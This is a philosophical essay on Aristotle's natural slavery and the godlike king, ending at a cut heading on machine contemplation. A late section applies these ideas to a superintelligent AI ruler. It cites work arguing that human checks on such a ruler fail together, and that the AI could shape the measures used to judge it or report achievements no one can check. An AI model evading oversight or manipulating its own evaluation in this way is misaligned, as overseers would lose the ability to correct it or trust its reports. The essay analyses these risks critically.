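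The condition seems to fail when we compare an angel with a stone. They have no powers in common. The angel's powers don't come from anything in the stone, so the angel is superior, as Oderberg wants. But the stone's powers don't come from the angel either, since God made stones. The only thing below a stone in Oderberg's hierarchy is formless matter, which doesn't wholly explain what stones can do. So the stone is also superior to the angel. Oderberg could avoid this by requiring the two kinds to share at least one power, but then angels and stones couldn't be ranked against each other.

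The part of Oderberg's definition that covers plants, animals and humans is not affected. It shows that we can rank powers precisely along broad lines. But Oderberg says that superiority has nothing to do with how long a thing lives or how well it flourishes, and he leaves aside what the hierarchy might imply in practice. He also denies that the hierarchy supports a social order, since a king and a serf have the same human essence and differ only in their roles. His definition doesn't give us a reason to say that a human being is worth more than an oak.

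### Should higher grades replace lower ones?

Even if humans are better than trout, it does not follow that the world would improve if humans took the place of trout, or that beings better than humans should take the place of humans. Aquinas rejects this inference when he discusses the angel and the stone. If variety is part of what makes a universe good, replacing every stone with an angel makes the universe worse. The full chain supports the stronger conclusion that every possible grade of being ought to exist. It therefore gives us a reason to want beings above us to exist alongside the lower grades, including us.

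Aristotle does not need to discuss replacement, because he thinks species last forever. His picture of the world also gives it little support. Fishes, birds and plants all belong to the order described in *Metaphysics* Λ 10, and humans need plants and animals for food, though that need gives us no reason to keep the kinds we don't eat.

Lovejoy explains that the principle of plenitude worked against the view that other creatures exist for our use. If God's purpose was to complete the series of creatures, each kind exists for its own sake, or at least for the sake of the series. But the idea that they exist for us remained popular in the eighteenth century. The French archbishop Fénelon thought that even fierce animals were useful, because men who liked fighting could fight them instead of each other.

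The value of variety gives us a reason to preserve human beings as a kind, but a few thousand of us would be enough for that. Similarly, a collector who wants one of every stamp will protect his only copy of a rare one but may throw away duplicates. Aquinas says that new species add more to the good of the universe than new individuals of the same species do. He also accepts that lions could not live if they killed no donkeys. So the argument against replacing a whole grade of creatures doesn't protect any particular member of it. The argument would also give us a reason to preserve malaria parasites.

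The version of the chain that unfolds in time is more favourable to replacement, because a kind can exist for a time and then disappear without making history as a whole incomplete. But this only allows humans to disappear and doesn't give a reason why they should. To argue that humans should make way for something higher, one would also have to claim that the higher beings can't exist alongside us and that their existence is worth more than ours. Addison's version needs neither claim, because in it humans don't have to make way for anyone. The human soul eventually becomes as perfect as the angel is now, while the angel becomes more perfect still.

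## Does greater reasoning power justify ruling or using those who have less?

Oderberg denies that his hierarchy of beings supports a social order. Aristotle, by contrast, argues in Book I of the *Politics* that some people reason so much less well than others that it is right to own them, and that slavery is good for them.

Aristotle discusses slavery as part of a larger argument against people who thought that a master, the head of a household, a king and a statesman all have the same skill and differ only in how many people they rule. *Rethinking Natural Slavery in Aristotle* (Borçin 2024) takes the target of this argument to be a passage in Plato's *Statesman*. Aristotle replies that a statesman governs free and equal citizens, who take turns in office, and that this is nothing like owning slaves. He then had to explain whom a master could rightly own. Some of his contemporaries said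 that owning another person is always unjust, because slavery exists only by law and is contrary to nature.

### The argument for natural slavery

Aristotle begins his account of slavery with tools, which a household needs and which can be living or lifeless. A ship's pilot, for example, uses a lifeless rudder and a living lookout. Some tools, such as a shuttle, make things, while others, such as a coat or a bed, are only used. Aristotle puts the slave, a living tool, in the second group because the slave helps his master to live rather than to manufacture things. He also considers the slave property, so the slave belongs wholly to his master, but the master doesn't belong to the slave.

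This tells us what a slave is, but not whether anyone ought to be one. Aristotle's argument that some people ought to be slaves runs through I.5 and I.13, roughly as follows:

1. In any whole made of parts, one part rules and another obeys. The soul rules the body, reason rules the appetites, and even a musical mode has a ruling element.
2. When the better part rules, the other part benefits. Tame animals, for example, are safer under human rule.
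3. Some human beings differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul, or a beast from a human being. The best thing they can do is use their bodies.
4. These people share in reason enough to apprehend it, but do not have it. They have no power to deliberate at all.
5. It is therefore better for them to have a master, and slavery is both beneficial and just.

Aristotle's own examples count against this argument. He says that the soul rules the body as a master rules a slave, but that the intellect rules the appetites as a statesman or king rules free people. The appetites can't reason but can follow reason, and Borçin thinks that natural slaves share in reason in the same way. If so, they resemble the appetites much more than the body, and the comparison supports ruling them as a statesman or king would rather than as a master would.

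### What do natural slaves lack?

The phrase about apprehending reason without having it could mean that natural slaves can follow instructions but can't work anything out for themselves. *Aristotle on natural slavery* (Heath, 2008) argues that Aristotle can't have believed this. In Heath's view, Aristotle regarded non-Greeks in general as natural slaves, with exceptions, but he also knew that the Egyptians had invented mathematics, the Babylonians were good astronomers, and the Persian king Xerxes had organised an invasion of Greece.

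Heath therefore limits the defect to one part of practical reason, deliberation about how to live well as a whole. Suppose a man sees a hungry beggar and a loaf of bread and wants to help. He can easily work out that the loaf would feed the beggar. But the loaf belongs to someone else, and a good deliberator takes that into account before handing it over. Heath's natural slave has ideas of right and wrong and can plan a single task cleverly, but he can't bring all the relevant considerations together so that his actions fit his own idea of a good life.

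Aristotle's natural slave can see the right answer when someone explains it. Heath compares this with his own difficulty with puzzles that ask which of several drawings shows the same object rotated. He can't find the answer, but he understands it once he sees it. He says that if a worthwhile life depended on such puzzles, he would be a natural slave.

Aristotle seems to think that climate makes some peoples natural slaves. He says in *Politics* VII.7 that the peoples of cold Europe have plenty of spirit but little intelligence, that the peoples of Asia are intelligent but lack spirit, and that the Greeks, who live in between, have both. Spirit (*thumos*) is the source of anger, affection, and the will to be independent. Heath suggests that people with too much of it act before they think, while people with too little tend to do fine things only for a reward. He adds that the theory would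 make him, as a northern European, a natural slave. He rejects it and wants only to explain how an intelligent person could have believed it.

Borçin thinks the defect must be much worse than this. Aristotle says the slave lacks the deliberative part of the soul "completely", and crafts require deliberation too. On her reading, a natural slave can decide how to cut a piece of leather, but he can't master the shoemaker's craft. She compares him to the assistants in Plato's *Laws* who pick up medicine by watching a doctor. He could earn a living without a master but never live a happy life.

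Borçin also denies that Aristotle thought most non-Greeks were natural slaves. Aristotle says that natural slaves can't form a state, yet he ranks the constitution of Carthage, in North Africa, among the best. If Borçin is right, Egyptian mathematics isn't evidence of what natural slaves can do.

Carthage is strong evidence against any claim about all non-Greeks. But Aristotle also says in I.2 that barbarians have no natural ruler among them and are a community of slaves, which favours Heath's reading. He probably never made these remarks consistent. Either reading weakens his defence of slavery. If Heath is right, a natural slave might be a better engineer than his master. If Borçin is right, few of the people Greeks actually owned would count as natural slaves, since many were skilled craftsmen.

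Scholars disagree about how permanent and how extreme the natural slave's defect in reasoning is. Borçin reports that Jill Frank and Richard Bodéüs think natural slaves are born with the same capacity for reason as anyone else but fail to develop it, because of their own conduct or poor education. Frank points out that Aristotle advises masters to offer slaves their freedom as a reward. But Aristotle also says that people are marked out for ruling or subjection from birth, and Heath gives a simpler explanation of the reward, which is that it gets better work from slaves. If Frank and Bodéüs were right, the defect would be a reason to educate slaves rather than to own them.

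Aristotle repeatedly calls natural slaves human, although Peter Garnsey thinks they are subhuman in Aristotle's account. Heath remarks that Aristotle treats them as a kind of human being, much as worker bees are a kind of bee and not something less than bees.

### How could a master recognise one?

Aristotle admits that many actual slaves are not natural slaves. By custom, people captured in war belonged to the victors. But the war might be unjust, and even in a just war the captives might include people of the highest rank. Nobody would say that such people deserved slavery. Aristotle agrees that capture alone doesn't make someone a natural slave, so some masters have no right to the people they own.

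The master then needs some way of telling which people he may own. Aristotle says that nature would like to give slaves strong bodies and free people upright ones, but that "the opposite often happens". He thinks that if some people looked as splendid as statues of the gods, everyone would agree that the rest should serve them. He argues that superiority of soul is an even better reason for service, but admits that the soul's beauty is not visible. Ancestry doesn't settle the matter either, because good parents don't always have good children, though Aristotle says nature intends them to.

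Aristotle's justification of slavery depends on a fact that a master can't see and has a strong interest in getting wrong. People under orders also have few chances to show that they could run their own lives. Heath cites a 1985 experiment in which hierarchical roles changed how participants saw people's traits, even though they knew the roles were assigned at random. A Greek master, who had never seen his slaves in any other role, was in a much worse position to judge than the participants.

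In I.13, Aristotle raises another puzzle. If slaves can be brave and temperate, it is unclear how they differ from free people, but it would be absurd to say they can't, since they are human and share in reason. He answers that a slave needs just enough virtue to do his work, and that the master should help him acquire it. So he criticises people who say we should only give slaves orders, because he thinks slaves need admonition even more than children do. But a person who can recognise a good reason to live differently when he hears one seems to need a teacher or a friend rather than an owner.

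Aristotle says master and slave can be friends. In *Politics* I.6 he says they are friends with a common interest when the relation is natural, but not when it rests only on law and force. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.11 he says there is no friendship with a slave as a slave, though there can be with him as a human being. Heath thinks the same distinction applies to justice, so a slave has no claims as a slave but keeps those he has as a human being. For example, if his master promises him freedom in return for good service, it would be unjust to break the promise.

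This makes Aristotle more humane but his theory less stable. A slave who accepts such an offer has weighed years of hard work against being free afterwards, which is a decision about his life as a whole. Heath notes that Malcolm Schofield denies that natural slaves could make contracts at all. Schofield's view would protect the theory but remove Heath's example of a claim that the slave keeps.

### From taking advice to being owned

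The simplest objection to Aristotle is that there are no natural slaves, because no nation or class of people lacks the power to deliberate. A few individuals have cognitive disabilities so severe that others must make most of their decisions, and one might ask whether Aristotle's argument works for them.

In *Aristotle's Irredeemable Ableism*, published in Church Life Journal, Christopher Frey argues that greater reasoning power doesn't justify ruling or using those who have less. He accepts that it is often better to follow someone else's judgement than one's own, as when children follow their parents or friars vow to obey their superiors. Frey thinks we might have turned Aristotle's view into a defensible account of care if Aristotle had said only that some people need guidance. But Aristotle concludes that these people should be property, and nothing in his premises supports that. A carer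 decides what is best for the person in her care, whereas a master uses his slave for his own purposes and improves him, in Frey's comparison, as a butcher sharpens his knives.

Aristotle can't easily deny this, because he says in *Politics* III.6 that a master rules mainly for his own benefit and that the slave benefits only incidentally. Heath suggests that the slave benefits because the master's judgement makes up for what he lacks, as glasses make up for poor eyesight. On this account, by helping his master to live well, the slave takes part in a worthwhile life he could not have led alone.

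This is a weak benefit. A horse that carries a philosopher to Athens contributes to a philosophical life, but its own life becomes no more philosophical. Aristotle also says that masters who can afford it leave their households to a steward and spend their time on philosophy or politics. Heath points out that the steward is himself a slave. The other slaves would therefore get most of their guidance from someone with the same defect.

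### The debate at Valladolid

Aristotle's argument had its most famous political use eighteen centuries after his death. In 1550 and 1551 the emperor Charles V convened a panel of theologians and jurists at Valladolid, in Spain, to consider whether the Spanish could justly make war on the peoples of the Americas to rule and convert them. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a scholar who had translated the *Politics* into Latin, argued that the Indians were barbarians and natural slaves, and that the Spanish could justly fight them if they refused to obey.

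Sepúlveda had some support in Aristotle's text. In the chapter where Aristotle says that animals exist for human use, he also says that hunting is a proper art to practise against wild beasts and against people "who, though intended by nature to be governed, will not submit". He calls such a war naturally just. Sepúlveda also argued, without relying on natural slavery, that war would end idolatry, save the victims of human sacrifice, and open the way for missionaries.

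His opponent was Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar and former bishop of Chiapas who had spent much of his life in the Americas. Las Casas distinguished several meanings of "barbarian" and said that Aristotle's argument applied only to wild people who could not govern themselves. He thought such people must be rare, because nature rarely fails, and he pointed out that the Indians had cities, laws and skilled crafts. He argued that even if they had been barbarians of the worst kind, Christians should have won them over gently instead of hunting them. The judges never gave a joint verdict.

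The point about nature was clever, because Aristotle thinks that nature achieves its ends at least for the most part. The point about cities resembles Borçin's about Carthage. Both are good replies to Sepúlveda, but neither challenges the principle itself. If the Indians' freedom depended on their having cities and laws, a people with neither might still be justly denied it. Frey's objection is better here because it doesn't depend on how well anyone governs himself.

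Frey says that defenders of slavery in the American South also appealed to Aristotle very widely. They had to ignore much of the *Politics*, since Aristotle denies that the shape of a body reveals the soul of a slave. Frey even says that Aristotle opposed the only kinds of slavery he would have encountered. That seems too generous, given what Aristotle says about barbarians and about war on those who refuse to submit.

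### Shuttles that weave by themselves

While discussing tools, Aristotle imagines a household without slaves. He says that if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves, obeying orders or anticipating them, master craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves. He compares such tools to two legendary examples: the statues of Daedalus, which could move, and the tripods made by the god Hephaestus, which entered the gods' assembly by themselves.

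Aristotle's remark that masters would not need slaves if shuttles wove by themselves shows how much of his theory depends on the masters' needs. He thinks that virtue requires leisure, and that somebody has to do the work that makes leisure possible. Heath concludes that if everyone were a natural master, either nobody would have leisure or some people would have to enslave others unjustly, so on Aristotle's view it is better that natural slaves exist. Ober and Tasioulas (2024), in *AI Ethics with Aristotle*, say more bluntly that Aristotle willed natural slaves into being because his ideal city needed them. But needing something isn't evidence that it exists. If slavery were good for slaves, self-weaving shuttles would deprive them of a benefit, yet Aristotle mentions no such loss.

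In a 2017 essay on the history of intelligence for the magazine Aeon, the philosopher Stephen Cave argued that Western thinkers since Plato and Aristotle have treated intelligence as a right to rule. Europeans used this idea to justify colonies, and men used it to exclude women from politics. Cave thinks it also explains why many people fear intelligent machines, since anyone who believes the cleverest should be in charge will expect cleverer machines to take over. He asks whether we would be as afraid if we thought the wisest people were those with no interest in power.

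Cave is probably right about where some of the fear of intelligent machines comes from, but this doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. A man who has cheated at cards may be the first to suspect another player, and he may be right. A machine could also do great harm without claiming any right to rule. Cave thinks people are more likely to be harmed because they gave machines badly chosen goals than because machines want to conquer them.

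Ober and Tasioulas conclude that we should build AI systems as "intelligent tools", which people use after deciding for themselves which ends are worth pursuing and how. Such tools could take over degrading work but should not take over work in general, because Ober and Tasioulas, unlike Aristotle, think that working for others can be a large part of a good life. They also think that we should not try to build machines with human or superhuman reason. If we did build them, it would be wrong to use them as tools, even if we could, because we would be repeating Aristotle's mistake.

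This warning is sensible, but it leaves a difficulty about AI tools. Ober and Tasioulas say that AI systems pursue the goals we give them and can't stand back to ask whether they ought to. Aristotle says something very similar about natural slaves, especially on Heath's reading, in which a slave may be extremely intelligent in every other way. If being unable to deliberate about ends doesn't justify owning a person, it can't justify owning a machine either.

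There must be some other difference, and the most plausible one is that a hammer or a spreadsheet has no life that can go well or badly for it. Ober and Tasioulas suggest something like this when they say that language models have no lives to live in a world they share with us. They also quote Nigel Shadbolt and Roger Hampson's observation that a bomb-disposal robot feels no pain and has no fear of death. If that is the relevant difference, a machine's reasoning ability alone wouldn't settle whether it was wrong to use it. We would need to know whether the machine had interests. Its owners would be tempted to deny that it did, as a Greek master would with a slave, because admitting it would mean losing a useful possession. Ober and Tasioulas were describing the systems of 2024, and they don't rule out later ones with practical reason comparable to ours.

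### Would the argument justify killing or replacing the ruled?

Even if natural slaves existed and Aristotle's argument about them were sound, it would justify only ruling them, not killing them. He defends the master's authority partly by saying that master and slave have the same interest, which they could not share if the slave were dead, and he adds that abusing this authority harms both. In *Politics* VII.2 (as translated in *The Complete Aristotle*), he says that people may command only those "who are intended to be subjects", just as they may hunt only edible wild animals for food or sacrifice, and never human beings. Heath takes this to protect natural slaves too, because they are human.

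War is the exception, because Aristotle allows people to fight natural slaves who refuse to submit, and some of them would certainly die. But the purpose of such a war is to rule them, so it gives no reason to kill those who have surrendered or whom nobody wants to rule.

The self-weaving shuttles are a better test because they remove the master's reason for keeping slaves. Heath says nobody would then have a reason to capture natural slaves or a duty to enslave them for their own good. They could go on living in their own communities. The shuttles would replace them as workers, but this is no reason to replace them as living beings, because their claims as humans never depended on their usefulness. Heath's account suggests instead that once machines can do the work, it would be best for nobody to have this defect, since the need for workers was the only reason to think it better that some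 people had it.

An argument from weaker reasoning to permissible killing needs a further premise about what makes killing wrong. Frey finds one in Peter Singer, who holds that rationality, autonomy and self-awareness are relevant to the wrongness of killing and that belonging to the human species is not. Frey infers that such a view would permit us to do anything to people with severe cognitive disabilities. That doesn't follow, since Singer thinks that suffering matters regardless of who suffers. But Singer's view, unlike Aristotle's theory of slavery, does connect mental capacity with the wrongness of killing.

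Aristotle's theory of natural slavery also wouldn't let a much more intelligent being enslave ordinary people. He says that natural rulers and natural subjects differ in kind, "which the difference of more and less never is", and his natural slave can't deliberate at all. A woman who plans her own life doesn't lose that ability when someone who plans far better moves in next door. She would often be wise to take her neighbour's advice, but she may refuse it. Ober and Tasioulas make a similar point about democracy, where some citizens are cleverer or know more than others, but everyone above a certain threshold of reason has an equal share in deciding. Aristotle is less sure what to do about one person of incomparable virtue.

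## Should a person of godlike virtue rule without limits?

In Book III of the *Politics*, Aristotle considers a person with more virtue and political ability than all the other citizens put together. Those citizens are free and can run their own lives, as natural slaves supposedly can't. Aristotle concludes that in the best city everyone should gladly obey this person for life, and that no law should bind him.

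Aristotle argues that the best flutes should go to the best flute-player, even if someone else is taller or comes from a better family, because height and birth don't help anyone play. Likewise, a city should give its offices to the people who contribute most to its purpose. That purpose is a good life, so virtue counts for more than wealth or free birth, though a city needs those too. The ruler must also aim at the common good, which distinguishes a king from a tyrant, who rules for his own good.

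In III.13 Aristotle says that a man of incomparable virtue is like "a God among men" and no longer counts as part of the city. It would be unjust to give him only an equal share of power. Laws are for people who are equal in birth and ability, so they don't apply to him, and anyone who tried to make laws for him would look ridiculous.

Aristotle supports this with a fable by Antisthenes, a follower of Socrates, in which the hares make speeches to the other animals demanding equality for all. Vander Waerdt reports in *Kingship and Philosophy in Aristotle's Best Regime* that the lions reply by asking the hares where their claws and teeth are. The fable is badly chosen, because claws and teeth give lions strength but not justice, and lions eat hares. It would suit a defence of tyranny better than one of a king who rules for the good of his subjects.

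### Banishing the best man

Some Greek democracies instead dealt with outstanding people by ostracism, in which the citizens voted to send someone away for a number of years because he had become too powerful through wealth, friends or some other influence. Aristotle compares this to the advice that Periander, the tyrant of Corinth, gave to his fellow tyrant Thrasybulus. Periander said nothing to the messenger but cut off the tallest ears of corn until the field was level. Aristotle also mentions the myth that the Argonauts left Heracles behind because he was so far superior to the rest of the crew.

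Aristotle thinks good regimes, as well as bad ones, remove people who stand out too much. He compares them to a painter, who won't give a figure a foot that is out of proportion, however beautiful it is, and to a chorus-master, who won't admit a singer who is louder or better than all the others. Ostracism therefore has "a kind of political justice", although a good lawgiver would arrange things so that the city never needed it. Aristotle complains that cities instead used it to win factional fights.

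The best city can't banish a man of outstanding virtue. Vander Waerdt explains that a good citizen is the same as a good human being only in this city. A democracy can banish someone for being too good and still pursue its aim of equality, but doing so would conflict with the purpose of a city that exists to make people good. Aristotle adds that the citizens can't rule over such a man either, since that would be like claiming to rule over Zeus. In III.17 he also rejects killing him or making him take turns in office, and concludes that "the only alternative" is for everyone to obey him permanently.

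The citizens could instead elect him every year and keep the power to dismiss him, or ask for his advice and then decide for themselves. Aristotle would probably say that both arrangements still treat the man as a subject. But in III.11 Aristotle allows ordinary citizens to elect officials and call them to account, even though the officials may be better people than the citizens. A very just man would have little reason to resent having to explain his decisions.

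### Many judges and the rule of law

Aristotle's best argument against rule by one person is also in III.11. He says that many ordinary people may judge better together than a few excellent ones, just as a feast to which many contribute is better than a dinner that one person pays for. Different people notice different parts of a play, and together they judge the whole. Specialists also aren't always the best judges. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

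Scholars usually call this the summation argument. Riesbeck, in *Aristotle on Political Community*, thinks the name is misleading, because the group benefits from its members' variety as well as their number. He also points out that the argument can fail either because the people are too corrupt to govern or because they govern well but not nearly as well as one outstanding person. In the second case, Aristotle would exclude people who are fit to hold office.

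Riesbeck notes, following David Keyt, that the outstanding person must apparently govern better than any other group, including groups that he belongs to. If he is a superb judge of when to go to war but the local fishermen know more about the harbour, a council of him and the fishermen would probably defend the city better than he would alone. To deserve sole rule, he would have to gain nothing from sharing decisions with anyone. Aristotle himself reports the argument that kings need many eyes, ears, hands and feet, and so make colleagues of their friends. A king can consult the fishermen without sharing power, but then his rule is better partly because of what they know.

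There is also a case for law. Defenders of kingship say that laws are general and can't deal with particular cases. They point out that doctors in Egypt may change a patient's treatment after the fourth day. Their opponents reply that a doctor has no reason to depart from his rules out of friendship, whereas officials do many things from spite or favouritism. They add that a patient who suspected his enemies had bribed his doctor would rather be treated using the rules in a book.

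The opponents say that to put a man in charge is to let in a beast as well, because appetite and anger corrupt "even the best" rulers. They call law "intelligence but without desire", in Pakaluk's translation of III.16. Aristotle presents this as part of other people's case against absolute kingship among equals, though readers often quote it as his own opinion. In III.17 he agrees with them about equals, saying that a good man should not be master over other good men, even if he is better than they are. The only exception is the godlike man, who must surpass everyone else so far that they cannot be compared with him, and who must presumably be free of the passions that corrupt the best of ordinary rulers.

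### Did Aristotle mean it?

In Book VII, where he describes the best city in detail, Aristotle seems to drop the idea. He grants that if some people surpassed the rest as much as gods and heroes do, first in body and then in soul, and their subjects could plainly see it, it would be better for them to rule always. But he says in *A Treatise on Government* that such rulers are hard to find. The explorer Scylax had reported that the kings of India were like this, but Aristotle knows of no such kings. He therefore thinks the citizens should take turns ruling and obeying. Another reason he gives is that an unjust constitution rarely lasts, since the people it shuts out will join anyone who wants a revolution.

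The text doesn't fit well with some readers' suspicion that Aristotle was thinking of the kings of Macedon. He had a motive for praising kings, since he had taught the young Alexander the Great. But he lists five kinds of kingship in III.14 and doesn't name Macedon as an example of any of them. He also worries that a king will leave his power to his children even if they are no better than anyone else, which would be tactless to say to a hereditary dynasty. A conqueror would also be a strange model, because Aristotle thinks the best city should not aim at ruling its neighbours.

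Vander Waerdt thinks Aristotle meant the godlike king as a serious ideal, and that having citizens take turns ruling is the second-best arrangement. In his view, the king's virtue is different in kind from everyone else's. He argues that Aristotle calls things incomparable when they don't belong to the same kind, much as a musical note can't be higher than a tree. By combining their virtue, the citizens could perhaps surpass a king who simply had more ordinary virtue than each of them, but not one whose virtue is of another kind.

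Vander Waerdt identifies this virtue with the "heroic and divine" virtue that Aristotle mentions in *Nicomachean Ethics* VII.1 as the opposite of bestiality. Aristotle's example is the Trojan prince Hector, whose father says in Homer that he seemed the child of a god. Heroic virtue goes beyond the moral virtue people can ordinarily reach. It also differs from the philosopher's virtue because people show it through great deeds for the city, not through contemplation.

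This would explain why the king agrees to rule. In Plato's *Republic* the philosophers would rather philosophise, and the city has to compel them to govern. Aristotle objects that Plato makes his guardians unhappy. A heroic king would have no such conflict, since he finds his happiness in doing good to the city. Vander Waerdt cites a fragment of a lost work, *On Kingship*, in which Aristotle says that philosophising hinders a king, who should listen to real philosophers instead.

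It would also explain why the citizens agree to obey. They are spirited people who would normally want a share in ruling. But the best city educates them to value leisure, which they spend on music, poetry and, for those capable of it, philosophy. Politics takes time away from these pursuits, so they are glad to leave it to someone else.

Vander Waerdt solves a real problem, but his solution relies heavily on a few short passages. In III.17 Aristotle says that the king surpasses all the others in virtue, which seems to mean that he has more of the same virtue, not a different kind. Vander Waerdt also admits that Aristotle says very little about what heroic virtue is. It isn't obvious that a virtue above the human kind would include concern for human beings, since Aristotle's gods have no use for justice.

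The citizens may also lose more than Vander Waerdt allows. He notes that, for Aristotle, people acquire practical wisdom partly by holding office, but he answers that politics interferes with something better. That answer works if happiness lies mainly in contemplation and similar activities. But if happiness includes acting justly in public life, as an inclusivist would say, the king deprives his subjects of part of it, however well he treats them.

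Riesbeck argues that the passage also supports rule by the many. People this good are extremely rare, so by describing one, Aristotle shows how much it would take to defeat the case for rule by the many. But Riesbeck doesn't think this is Aristotle's only purpose, since Aristotle says explicitly that justice would require one-man rule if such a person appeared. This seems right. Aristotle accepted this consequence of his theory of merit, but he didn't expect any city to have to act on it.

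### A superhuman ruler

An AI far more capable than any human may look like the ruler Aristotle failed to find. In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, Inoue applies Aristotle's classification of regimes to such an AI. A single dominant AI would be a monarch or philosopher-king if it took human welfare into account, and a tyrant if it pursued only its own objectives.

This uses only half of Aristotle's test. He asks whose good a ruler serves, but he also denies that good intentions entitle a good man to rule over his equals. The AI would need incomparable virtue too, and cleverness isn't a virtue. An AI that proves theorems or designs drugs better than anyone else has no more claim to govern than a good-looking person has to the best flute. Skill at predicting the results of policies is more relevant, but a tyrant could use that skill as well as a king.

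Aristotle also requires that the ruler's superiority be evident to the ruled. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) gives a reason to think this condition becomes harder to meet as the gap between ruler and ruled grows. Rost argues that theories of government rest on the assumption, usually unstated, that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. A central bank knows more about money than a legislature does, but legislators can question its officials, see whether prices are stable, and replace the people in charge. If one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. When the ruler is far more intelligent than its overseers, the checks tend to fail together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge the ruler's performance.

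Rost tests a much more modest arrangement than Aristotle's kingship. The AI has authority over one limited area, such as checking that states comply with a treaty. Humans can suspend or dissolve its role, they must renew it periodically, and the AI at least tries to do its job. Even so, Rost finds structural failures on four of six criteria:

- Citizens can't assess its reasons, if its thinking is beyond human understanding and not merely hidden.
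- It could interfere with them at will, whether or not it ever does.
- Its authority tends to spread, because legislatures keep finding more things that it does better.
- Everyone depends on a single system, whose failure could be catastrophic.

Rost thinks better institutions might solve the last two problems, but that the first two need new political theory. Meeting the other two criteria, accountability and people's ability to correct or shut down the system, depends heavily on technical progress.

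Aristotle could answer the first problem with his remark about the feast. A guest doesn't need to know how to cook to judge a meal, and citizens might judge an AI by its results without following its reasoning. Rost considers a similar idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz and calls it the most promising route to legitimate rule by AI. But the AI might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It might also influence the measures people use to judge it. If it reported that it had prevented three wars, citizens would have no result they could check for themselves. This is a good reply to Aristotle, although it depends on how large the gap is and on what the AI is in charge of, since people can count deaths from a disease much more easily than wars that never happened.

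The second problem shows a deeper disagreement. Rost relies on Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person is perfectly kind. Aristotle doesn't think that willing subjects of a godlike king suffer any injustice. Rost anticipates the complaint that a superhuman ruler was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory, and replies that courts, central banks and other existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards. This shows that not everything fails the standards, but not that Aristotle should accept them.

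Aristotle has reason to be cautious about rule by an AI. An AI without anger or greed would be like law in that respect, but it might still have bad goals. Citizens can read a law before it applies to them and amend it when it works badly, and the case for law in *Politics* III.16 mentions such amendments. Just as a patient who suspects his doctor has reason to prefer treatment from a medical book, people who can't tell whether an AI's goals are good have reason to prefer written law.

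In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. Meta's Alexandr Wang and OpenAI's Sam Altman opposed a handover. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported his reply that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task such as driving a car. Axios, which published Mills's article, stood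 by it.

According to Mills, people who favour handing over decisions to machines point out that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive less. Although this is a good argument for letting a machine drive, it is a poor one for letting a machine govern, because the passenger still chooses where the car goes.

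## Could a machine contemplate in Aristotle's sense?

Aristotle imagined shuttles that weave by themselves, but he never asked whether a tool could understand anything. To apply his views to AI, we have to gather what he says about contemplation from several works. They give six conditions:

1. Contemplating is an activity that is complete at every moment, not a process like building a house (*Metaphysics* Θ 6).
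2. The thinker grasps first principles directly and also derives other truths from them step by step (*Posterior Analytics* II.19).
3. The intellect takes on the form of what it thinks about, and has no bodily organ (*De Anima* III.4).
4. Human thinkers need mental images, which come from perception (*De Anima* III.7–8).
5. The thinker is alive, with a source of activity in itself (*Physics* II.1 and *De Anima* II.1).
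6. The thinker thinks for the sake of thinking (*Nicomachean Ethics* X.7).

The second and fourth conditions apply only to thinkers like us, because Aristotle's god thinks without steps or images.

### Seeing and building

In *Metaphysics* Θ 6, Aristotle tests whether something is an activity by comparing the present and perfect tenses of the verb. A person who is seeing a tree has already seen it, but a person who is building a house has not yet built it, and stops building it once he has. Learning and recovering from an illness are processes like building, while understanding, living well and being happy are activities like seeing.

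Myles Burnyeat argued in *Kinēsis vs. energeia* that this passage doesn't fit the plan of the book it appears in. *Being as Activity* replies that the book needs the passage because the passage connects activity with being an end. The dispute matters little here, since Aristotle draws much the same contrast in *Nicomachean Ethics* X.4. There he says that fluting a temple's columns is different from laying its base, and that neither is the building of a whole temple, whereas seeing is complete at every moment.

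Aristotle's test separates activities like building, which are complete only at the end, from activities like seeing, which are complete at every moment. The test applies to what someone is doing under a certain description. A man walking to the market has not yet walked there, but if he is strolling with no destination, he has already strolled. A language model's activity seems closer to building, since it produces an answer one small piece of text at a time, through a long series of calculations for each piece, and stops when the answer is finished. But the brain of someone looking at a tree also changes from one moment to the next, and she still counts as seeing under Aristotle's test.

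Even a very simple machine can pass the test under some descriptions. A smoke alarm that is monitoring a kitchen has already monitored it, but nobody thinks the alarm contemplates. So the test can't show that a machine understands anything. It shows only that understanding, if a machine had it, would have to be an activity the machine could continue after finding the answer.

### First principles and the steps from them

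Kakas (2025), in *Aristotle's Original Idea For and Against Logic in the era of AI*, traces AI back to Aristotle's discovery that reasoning has patterns that hold for any subject. If all bananas are four-legged and all four-legged things are runners, then all bananas are runners. A machine can confirm that this argument is valid without knowing what a banana is.

For Aristotle, a scientific proof must be valid, and its premises must be true and explain the conclusion. In *Posterior Analytics* I.13, he notes that we can infer that the planets are near from the fact that they don't twinkle. This inference establishes that they are near without giving the reason, since they don't twinkle *because* they are near.

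In *Posterior Analytics* II.19, Aristotle describes how we come to know the starting points that every explanation needs. Perception leaves memories, many memories of the same thing make up experience, and from experience a universal comes to rest in the soul. He compares this to a routed army in which one man makes a stand, then another, until the line has formed again.

Training a modern AI system looks a little like this, since the system forms general patterns from a vast number of examples and engineers don't write them in. In *Virtuous AI?*, Tabaczek (2024), writing in the tradition of Thomas Aquinas, is willing to call such abstraction "machine" understanding, though he considers it only an analogue of ours. It is hard to tell whether a system grasps a principle or has merely learned to use it. The same is true of people, since a student may use a rule of algebra for years before she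 sees why it holds.

### Intellect without an organ

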